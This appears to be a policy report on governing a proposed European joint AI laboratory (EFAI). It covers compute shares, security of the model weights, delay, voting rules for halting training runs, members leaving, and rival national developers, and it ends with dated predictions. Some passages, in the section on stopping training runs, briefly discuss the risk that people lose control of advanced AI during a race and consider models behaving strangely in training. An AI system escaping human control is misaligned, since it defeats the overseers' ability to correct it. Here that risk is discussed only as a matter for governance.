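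EFAI would find it hard to apply this rule to its models. Anyone can download a published model, so the right to use it gives members nothing extra. EFAI would have to offer something scarcer, such as computing time for a member's own researchers or a place for them on a project.

### Contributions in computer time

The governments plan to contribute their share of EFAI as hours on public supercomputers, which removes one cause of work-share disputes. A government that provides time on a national machine spends its money at home, so its domestic spending automatically matches its contribution.

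Partners would still have to agree how much each GPU hour counts. Suppose two countries each promise 10 million GPU hours, but one country's chips do three times as much work in an hour. That country would provide half the hours but three quarters of the work. If access depends on contributions, the country with the slower chips will want to count hours. ESA has a similar difficulty when it decides how much each kind of contract should count towards a country's return.

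The machines may also be hard to combine. Google mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality, according to Douillard. But European supercomputers use chips from different manufacturers, with different software, and each machine has its own queue of national researchers. A government could slow the laboratory down without opposing it, by leaving the laboratory's jobs in the queue.

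The new training methods can tolerate some of this, because the central program carries on without a site that drops out. In Reddy's simulation of a tiny model, the final error was 2 to 4 per cent higher when each site missed a tenth of the exchanges, and 7 to 16 per cent higher when each missed a fifth to a quarter. Long outages did the most harm. Larger models may behave differently.

Keeping the machines under national control has one advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that countries could contribute computing power without sending sensitive data to a central site. For example, a health ministry could let the model learn from hospital records that never leave the country. Abecassis and colleagues mention a Franco-British project already working on this kind of training. This wouldn't fully protect the data, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts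 of what it was trained on.

EFAI will most likely receive fewer useful hours than its founders announced and ask for more cash or a cluster of its own. Confidence in this prediction is moderate because the governments have so far said only that they are planning to give access. The prediction would be wrong if EFAI received its 100 million hours in each of its first two years, mostly on recent chips.

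### Who controls the training method

In the joint fighter project, the companies fought over who would make the final design decisions and over the knowledge behind them. In AI, the equivalent knowledge is the training method, including how a team selects its data, which experiments failed, and what to do when a run starts to go wrong. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading developers protect this knowledge as trade secrets and seldom patent it. Staff carry much of it in their heads, and they can change employers.

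The cause of the dispute also exists in AI, but it is weaker. Germany needed much of Dassault's knowledge just to maintain and modify its aircraft for forty years. A government that has a model's weights can run the model and adapt it with further training without knowing how the original team trained it. It would still need that knowledge to build the next model, and models go out of date in a year or two.

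Abecassis and colleagues want any agreement to protect the knowledge each partner brings and to share whatever the partners develop together, including trade secrets. This is sensible but probably not enough. The companies in the joint fighter project also agreed on access to each other's existing knowledge, but their quarrel over leadership resumed within a few years.

A laboratory that employs its own researchers is more likely to avoid the problem, because it develops its own method and no company has to hand one to a competitor. If national companies lent their engineers instead, as GCAP's partners do, each company would worry about what the others' engineers took back to their employers.

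Open hiring, meaning recruitment without regard to nationality or current employer, would help for the same reason. A national quota for researchers would be a form of work share. CFG says that hiring restrictions have plagued other European institutions, and it looked for a legal form that would avoid them. CERN's permanent staff control the design of its accelerators, which is some evidence for relying on permanent staff. But CERN has no trade secrets to protect, and American companies don't offer its engineers millions of dollars a year.

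### Whether Mistral or Cohere would act like Dassault

Dassault could hold out against its partners because it had skills they lacked, a fighter of its own to sell, and a government willing to pay for a national successor. The French company Mistral has some of the same strengths. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Mistral has its own models and presents itself as an independent alternative to American suppliers. In September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion, almost four times what EFAI's private partners have pledged over five years, at a valuation of €21 billion. It could therefore refuse a joint project whose partners wanted its training method.

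EFAI doesn't need that method, since it is a new laboratory and its founders have not asked Mistral to lead it. The comparison better fits proposals to build a joint developer out of existing companies. Under the plan by Tan and colleagues, for example, Mistral and several national organisations would train one model together, so somebody would have to choose between their methods. Mistral also lets customers run many of its models on their own computers, which gives partners one less reason to demand its secrets, though they would still need someone's method for the joint model.

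Cohere and Aleph Alpha settled the question of control by agreeing to become one company. They announced the plan in April 2026 and signed the deal on 16 September. They publicly call it a merger, but a source told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the combined company would be worth about $20 billion. When they signed, the companies still needed regulatory approval and expected to complete the deal by the end of the year.

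The company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere says it will employ more than 1,000 people and keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer. Its co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become chief research officer, so a researcher from the smaller company will lead research for both.

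Cohere risked less with this appointment than Dassault would have by opening its designs to Airbus, because the deal will leave no separate German competitor that could use what Weinbach learns. The national claims now concern offices, jobs and management posts, where they are less likely to interfere with training.

The merger is encouraging, but it is an easy case. Goldman writes that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with the American leaders, so both companies had reason to combine. Mistral has raised enough money that it needs a partner less. The merger is also too recent to show whether researchers in Toronto and Heidelberg will work well together.

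Germany will now have an interest in both Cohere and EFAI. It is considering a larger stake in Cohere, and the Schwarz group, one of EFAI's founding partners, has pledged €500 million to Cohere. If EFAI produced something worth selling, Germany might want Cohere to have it while France preferred Mistral, much as the two governments backed Airbus and Dassault respectively.

A serious fight over control therefore seems unlikely inside a new laboratory with its own staff, and likely in a project where several existing companies train one model together. Both predictions deserve only moderate confidence because they rest largely on a comparison with aircraft companies. A deadlock over who directs EFAI's research would count against the first prediction. The second would be wrong if Mistral and Cohere trained a frontier model together without a long dispute over who led the work.

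### A full copy for every partner

One argument for work shares is that a country making parts of an aircraft can keep it flying if its partners stop cooperating. This argument is much weaker for AI, because the laboratory can give each partner a full copy of the model weights at almost no cost, though the partner needs enough chips to run the model. Governments might still want work shares to create jobs or train researchers.

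The same copies create a security problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that seven governments each hold the weights and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing them to a spy or a careless employee. The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13 per cent a year. If six governments have a 1 per cent chance and the seventh has a 10 per cent chance, the total is about 15 per cent, mostly from one country. A leak from any partner harms all of them, so each would want a say in the others' security.

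Training across several countries makes the danger arise earlier. Under DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model during training, so governments that used DiLoCo to divide the work would also share the weights.

EFAI can avoid the problem for now by publishing its models, since nobody needs to steal a published model. If the laboratory built a model too dangerous or valuable to publish, it could run that model at one secure site and let members use it online. Members would then depend on the host country, when they are trying to escape the same kind of dependence on American suppliers.

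The founders will probably agree easily about publishing early models, then argue about who may hold copies of a restricted one. Confidence in this prediction is low because EFAI may never build a restricted model. It would be wrong if members accepted a single host, or copies for every member, without much argument.

### Delay at the frontier

Joint fighters took longer partly because the partners wanted different aircraft. AI projects mostly avoid this problem, because one general model can serve every partner, and each can adapt its copy afterwards. Waiting for other governments to approve plans and release money is the more worrying cause of delay.

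Under the cube-root rule, development time grows with the cube root of the number of partners. If it applied to a joint lab, a large data centre and a model trained in it that would take one country two years would take seven partners 3.8 years. Two years is plausible for one country, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less time than that.

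Meanwhile, the leading models would keep improving. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Partners | Time to build and train | Points the best models gain in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 28 |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 35 |
| 4 | 3.2 years | 44 |
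| 7 | 3.8 years | 54 |
| 18 | 5.2 years | 73 |

If one country and a group of seven both set out to match today's best model, the country would finish 28 points behind the leaders and the group 54 points behind. The group could raise its target along the way, but that would cost more. During the extra 1.8 years the group would take, a leading training run would become about five times as expensive at the 2.4-fold yearly cost growth that Abecassis and colleagues assume, or about ten times as expensive at CFG's 3.5-fold rate.

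The table is only an illustration, because the evidence for the rule is weak even for aircraft. A laboratory can also rent chips or use existing machines instead of building a data centre, as EFAI plans to.

EFAI's own history is better evidence, though it is a single case. During the eight-month delay to its launch, the leading models gained about nine points, assuming they improved at the average rate. If the laboratory starts work in the second quarter of 2027, 17 to 19 months will have passed since the first announcement in November 2025, and the models will have gained 20 to 22 points at that rate. A laboratory run by one country would also have needed part of that time to find money and staff.

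Delay also depends on how often the laboratory needs its governments' approval. Countries developing a fighter jet together usually negotiate a new contract for each phase. If EFAI's governments had to approve each large training run, the approvals could delay every model. The governments could avoid this by approving five years of funding and computing time at once and letting the director choose the projects.

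Putting one organisation in charge of the whole product seems to have helped Ariane and Airbus, though it did not protect the A400M from its buyers' demands. In AI, the best test so far may be the Commission's competition for a large open model, which gave the whole job to one team. It has not yet produced a result to compare with a joint laboratory's.

EFAI will probably miss some of its early dates. It is much harder to say whether sharing it among seven governments will delay it by months or years, though months seem likelier because the founders are using existing machines. The prediction of delay would look wrong if EFAI opened by the end of June 2027 and completed a large training run within a year. Germany's Next Frontier AI competition, which answers to one government, will be a useful comparison. If EFAI's researchers get from an approved idea to a trained model as quickly as the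 German teams, the number of governments probably matters less than the record of joint weapons projects suggests.

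## What the record predicts about vetoes, exits and rival labs

The damage a veto does depends on what happens when members fail to agree. A fighter project stops when its partners can't settle the next contract. A laboratory with staff, computers and five years of private money would probably carry on as before, so a veto could keep it from changing course.

EFAI's founders still have to choose their voting rules. EU law lets the members of a digital infrastructure consortium amend the voting rules in their statutes later, unless the Commission objects within 60 days. But if the founders start by requiring unanimity for every decision, they will presumably need a unanimous vote to change that rule.

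### Decisions that could divide the members

EFAI plans to work openly, so its members will have to decide how easily it can publish a model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the laboratory can't get them back. Suppose one government fears that a new model would help criminals break into computer systems, and the other six want to publish it. That government can stop the release if every release needs unanimous approval, but not if the director can publish unless a majority objects. Requiring unanimous approval is the safer default because a release can't be reversed, but it would be a nuisance for the small research models that make up most of a laboratory's output. The founders could require it only for models above an agreed level of capability.

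Military use may also divide members. Finland and Poland border Russia and might want the laboratory to help their armed forces, while voters elsewhere might object. Open publication eases this disagreement somewhat, since any army can download a published model. Members would still have to decide whether the laboratory's staff should work on defence projects whose results they couldn't publish.

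Exports should cause less trouble than they did for the Eurofighter. Germany could hold up a British sale because German factories made part of every aircraft, but no member will make an irreplaceable part of a trained model. However, if the laboratory keeps a model on its own servers, the country where they are located could refuse access to foreign customers. The location of the legal seat also matters because it determines which courts hear disputes between members and which country's law covers whatever EU law and the statutes leave open. As of February 2026, the founders had not chosen a location or a leader, according to MLex.

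EFAI's members will have less power over who joins. Other EU countries have a right to join, so Spain would not need to persuade a reluctant partner, whereas Germany may have to persuade Italy to let it into GCAP. Founders could still argue about how many votes and computing hours a newcomer gets. Countries outside the EU need an invitation, but the European Commission records that Ukraine became a founding member of another such consortium in October 2025, so Britain or Canada might be able to join EFAI.

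### Who can stop a training run

Suppose a model starts to behave strangely during training, and each of seven members independently favours a halt with probability 0.5. If a halt needs all seven votes, it happens with probability 0.5^7, or 0.8 per cent. If any member can order a halt, continuing requires unanimous consent, so the probability of a halt is 1 − 0.5^7, or 99.2 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the default, because the governments hold the same opinions in both cases.

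Governments would usually know something about the run, so a coin flip is too crude. Suppose instead that each government favours a halt 60 per cent of the time if the run is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it is safe. (These figures are invented.)

| Votes needed for a halt, out of seven | Chance of a halt if opinions are a coin flip | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a safe run |
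|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% | 52% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 90% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 3% | Almost never |

If five runs in 100 were dangerous, a rule that let any member halt a run would stop all five, along with about 50 of the 95 safe runs. Requiring three votes would stop four or five of the dangerous runs and only two or three of the safe ones. Three votes is the better rule if missing a dangerous run would lead only to some lost work or an embarrassing product. A lab that feared a catastrophe might accept the 50 false alarms.

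The model assumes that governments judge independently, but they probably wouldn't. Most of them would rely on the laboratory's own test results, so all seven would miss a danger the tests missed. Outside evaluators with their own access to the model might add more protection than a lower voting threshold.

A government might also order a halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as helping a national company catch up. Hungary's long block on money for Ukraine's weapons began with a demand about a Hungarian bank. A time limit would reduce the temptation. For example, one member could stop a run for 30 days, while a longer halt would need three votes. At the assumed rent of €2 per GPU hour, leaving EFAI's 11,400 chips idle for 30 days would waste about €16 million. Seven members could still stop the laboratory for seven months by taking turns, so the rule would also need a yearly limit on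 all such halts combined.

EFAI's governments may have a simpler way to stop work, because a government that lends a supercomputer can take the laboratory's jobs off it. A run entirely on that machine would stop without a vote, but one spread over several sites could continue. Governments without a large machine would have only their votes.

### When stopping is the point

In a fighter project, waiting for approval does little except delay an aircraft the partners want. In some designs for international AI projects, however, the power to stop is one of the intended benefits, as in Forethought's, which includes shared control of data centres and model weights. Under MAGIC, the proposal for a single global developer, a halt would have applied worldwide.

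The case for such powers depends on the dangers of moving too fast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country racing to build AI far more capable than people faces three dangers. A rival might overtake it, fear of a shift in power might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. They expect a race to weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. They write about the United States and China, and advise Washington to work on safety both alone and with others. But if they are right, some of the delay that several governments impose on a joint project is worth having, because a mistaken pause wastes months and a loss of control might be permanent.

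CFG makes a milder version of the argument for a European laboratory. It thinks a non-profit would not face the "release or perish" pressure on commercial developers, and could put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term capabilities.

The obvious objection is that developers outside the project would keep going. If a laboratory as small as EFAI stopped for a year, the leading American and Chinese labs would hardly be affected, their models would be just as dangerous, and Europe would depend on them a little more. The first danger Rendall and colleagues identify, being overtaken, supports this objection.

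The reply is strong against a halt meant to make the world safer but weak against one meant to contain the laboratory's own model. A model that helps people build weapons does harm if it leaks, whatever laboratories in California do. But a laboratory that trails the leaders will seldom be the first to meet a new danger, because the danger will usually have appeared already in more capable models elsewhere. EFAI might be an exception if it found an unusual method the leaders had neglected. Otherwise its most important safety decision will be whether to publish a model, and even that matters less if an equally capable open model is already available.

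Vetoes would have much more effect in a project that included the leading American developers, since a halt would then cover a large part of the frontier. But such a project would be hard to start, because a government determined to win the race has little reason to let its allies stop it. The countries most willing to accept a safety veto are therefore likely to be those with the least frontier development to halt.

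### How a better offer pulls a member out

A member can also escape an unwelcome decision by leaving, and will be tempted to leave when another country offers it something worth more than the rest of the project.

Suppose seven governments each still have €3 billion to pay, and each thinks the project has a 40 per cent chance of producing something worth €10 billion to it. Staying is then worth €4 billion minus €3 billion, or €1 billion. The United States offers one of them chips and secure access to American models, which that government values at €2 billion, so it leaves. The other six now have to pay €3.5 billion each. If the departure also cuts the chance of success to 35 per cent, staying is worth nothing to them, and the United States can win over the next member with almost any offer.

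Such offers can be cheap, because the American government can exempt an ally from export controls without spending money, and private companies would pay for any new data centres. Leicht also expects Washington to make threats and to bring in subjects that have little to do with AI, such as trade and security cooperation.

An American offer is worth less, however, if allies doubt that Washington will keep it, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gave them reason to. If the government in the example thought Washington had only a 40 per cent chance of keeping its word, it would value the offer at €0.8 billion and stay. The unreliability that makes allies want their own model therefore also makes them somewhat harder to lure away. Chips are a more believable offer than access to a model, because delivered chips keep working after a quarrel.

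The fighter projects suggest that outside offers weaken a commitment before they break it. Germany's order for F-35s, for example, did not end the joint fighter project, but it probably made the project easier for Merz to give up later.

EFAI is a less tempting target. Washington has little reason to break up a small laboratory that publishes its results, and members can take American offers without leaving, as Germany's agreement with Nvidia shows. A government that loses interest in EFAI will more likely stay a member and lend it fewer supercomputer hours than formally withdraw, because withdrawal would attract more press coverage.

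### Prepayment, forfeited shares and small groups

The irreversible prepayment that Leicht recommends would change this calculation. If each government had already paid €2 billion of its €3 billion, staying would be worth €4 billion minus the remaining €1 billion, or €3 billion, so the American offer of €2 billion would fail.

Prepayment discourages governments from leaving a joint project because they cannot get their money back, but it can also keep them in a project that is going badly. Concorde showed how expensive it can be when governments are unable to stop. With an AI project, governments would have to pay when they knew least about whether it would succeed.

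Computer time is particularly hard to contribute in advance. A government that leaves EFAI keeps its supercomputer, so the laboratory loses every hour it has not yet used. Cash, or chips that the laboratory owned, would be more secure.

Governments also have to be willing to bind themselves. EU law limits each member's liability for a consortium's debts to what it has contributed, unless the members choose to accept more. In October 2025, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all founders of EFAI, set up a consortium for open digital tools and kept that limit (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170*, 2025). They had no large debts to worry about, so their choice is only a hint of what they might accept for an AI laboratory.

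Lock-in periods are a softer form of commitment. A European radio astronomy consortium, for example, requires members to stay for five years and then give a year's notice before leaving. But a member can leave sooner if the others raise its annual contribution, so the commitment is weakest when the project runs over budget and most needs its members.

EFAI cannot make a departing member forfeit shares because, as a non-profit, it has none. It could take away the member's computing time, research places or claim on new companies, but the member could still read and use everything the laboratory published. Shares would give members a stronger reason to stay in the company Leicht proposes, but perhaps not in its early years. He thinks the company might need about two years to deploy a frontier model and expects members to try to leave during that period, when nobody knows whether the shares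 will be worth anything.

Small founding groups are more likely to stay complete, but this advantage is easy to overstate. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, a group of three has a 46 per cent chance of still being complete after five years, against 17 per cent for a group of seven. However, each departure from the group of three takes away a third of the contributions instead of a seventh, so both groups keep 77 per cent on average.

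A small group helps mainly if it leaves out the countries most likely to leave. Leicht would therefore start without Britain, Japan and South Korea, and would charge late joiners more. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting full votes. Even so, two of the joint fighter project's three members ended it.

Building a laboratory that can survive a member's departure may be easier than preventing the departure. Airbus kept its British wing designers when Britain withdrew, and an AI laboratory with its own staff would keep its researchers if a government left. If EFAI's founders share the planned hours equally, each will provide about 14 million a year, which the laboratory could replace for about €29 million at the assumed rent. Losing a large private partner might hurt more, since the companies have together pledged €160 million a year.

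### National champions alongside a joint laboratory

The founders don't expect EFAI to replace Europe's existing developers. The Élysée says Europe must keep supporting its companies and start-ups while it launches the laboratory. The next day, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI projects, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

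The companies do not intend to step aside either. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned of "leftovers" for Europe if it gave up on frontier models. The chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, made the same case. Both companies sell AI and so have a commercial interest in the argument, but they also have customers and supporters in government.

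Public money will keep other rivals going. The European Commission announced in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that the Italian company Domyn would lead the team building its open model, which is to cover all 24 official EU languages. Germany's competition aims to produce three more laboratories, and SPRIND promoted it with events in Zurich, Warsaw and Amsterdam. France, Germany and Italy will thus each have a favourite of their own while they belong to EFAI.

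Whether this is wasteful depends on the kind of research. Suppose four laboratories each try a different new method, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 per cent, so a single laboratory with all their money would need a better than 59 per cent chance to beat them. If all four try the same method, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance is only 20 per cent and three have wasted their money.

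Large training runs favour concentrating computing power. EFAI's planned computing hours would be enough to train Meta's biggest model of 2024 three times a year, but if four laboratories split them equally, none could train it once in a year. EFAI says it wants long-term research on neglected methods, so several laboratories should do Europe more good than harm, provided they don't all chase the same idea or outbid each other for the same few researchers. But a project to match the American leaders would need nearly all the chips it could get. That is a good reason for Leicht's plan to absorb existing companies, though the plan would also remove the fallback if his project failed.

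Overlap with national companies is less of a problem for EFAI than it was for fighter projects, because EFAI publishes its work openly. Mistral can use EFAI's discoveries for free, whereas Dassault and the Eurofighter companies guarded theirs. This should keep the national companies friendly as long as EFAI stays out of their markets. But EFAI also wants to create start-ups, and conflict may begin when one of them competes with Mistral or Cohere for a government contract. Leicht's project would reach that point sooner, because he thinks governments might have to push companies to use its models even when American ones are available.

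A national champion also makes a joint laboratory easier to neglect. If EFAI fails, France will still have Mistral, and Germany will have its interest in Cohere and whatever its competition produces. Luxembourg has no comparable developer. France and Germany, the two governments that first announced EFAI, may therefore need it least.

### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

EFAI's consortium could take from a few months to more than a year to set up. The Commission approved the consortium for open digital tools less than four months after its members applied, while the one that Ukraine joined was still adding founders more than ten months after its application. At the faster pace, the Commission would approve a January 2027 application by May, in time for EFAI's planned start in the second quarter.

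The prediction about safety halts is the most secure, because EFAI will be too new and too far behind the leading labs to alarm its members much. The prediction about the first serious dispute is closer to a guess.

| Prediction | Confidence | Signs to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Members will decide routine matters by majority but keep unanimity, or something close to it, for the budget or for changes to the statutes | Moderate | The full statutes, including how members can amend them |
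| No member will halt a training run on safety grounds before the end of 2028 | High | A written rule on who can order a halt, and any use of it |
| The first serious dispute will be about the seat, the director or money, rather than military use or the release of a model | Low to moderate | A late appointment, or a government that delays its approval |
| No founder will formally leave before the end of 2028, but at least one will provide much less computing time than it planned | Moderate | Hours delivered by each country, if the yearly reports that EU law requires include them |
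| At least one more EU country will join by the end of 2028 | Moderate to high | An application from Spain, and the votes and computing time it receives |
| Mistral, the EUROPA team and at least one winner of Germany's competition will still be building their own models at the end of 2028 | High | New public contracts or funding, and researchers moving between them and EFAI |
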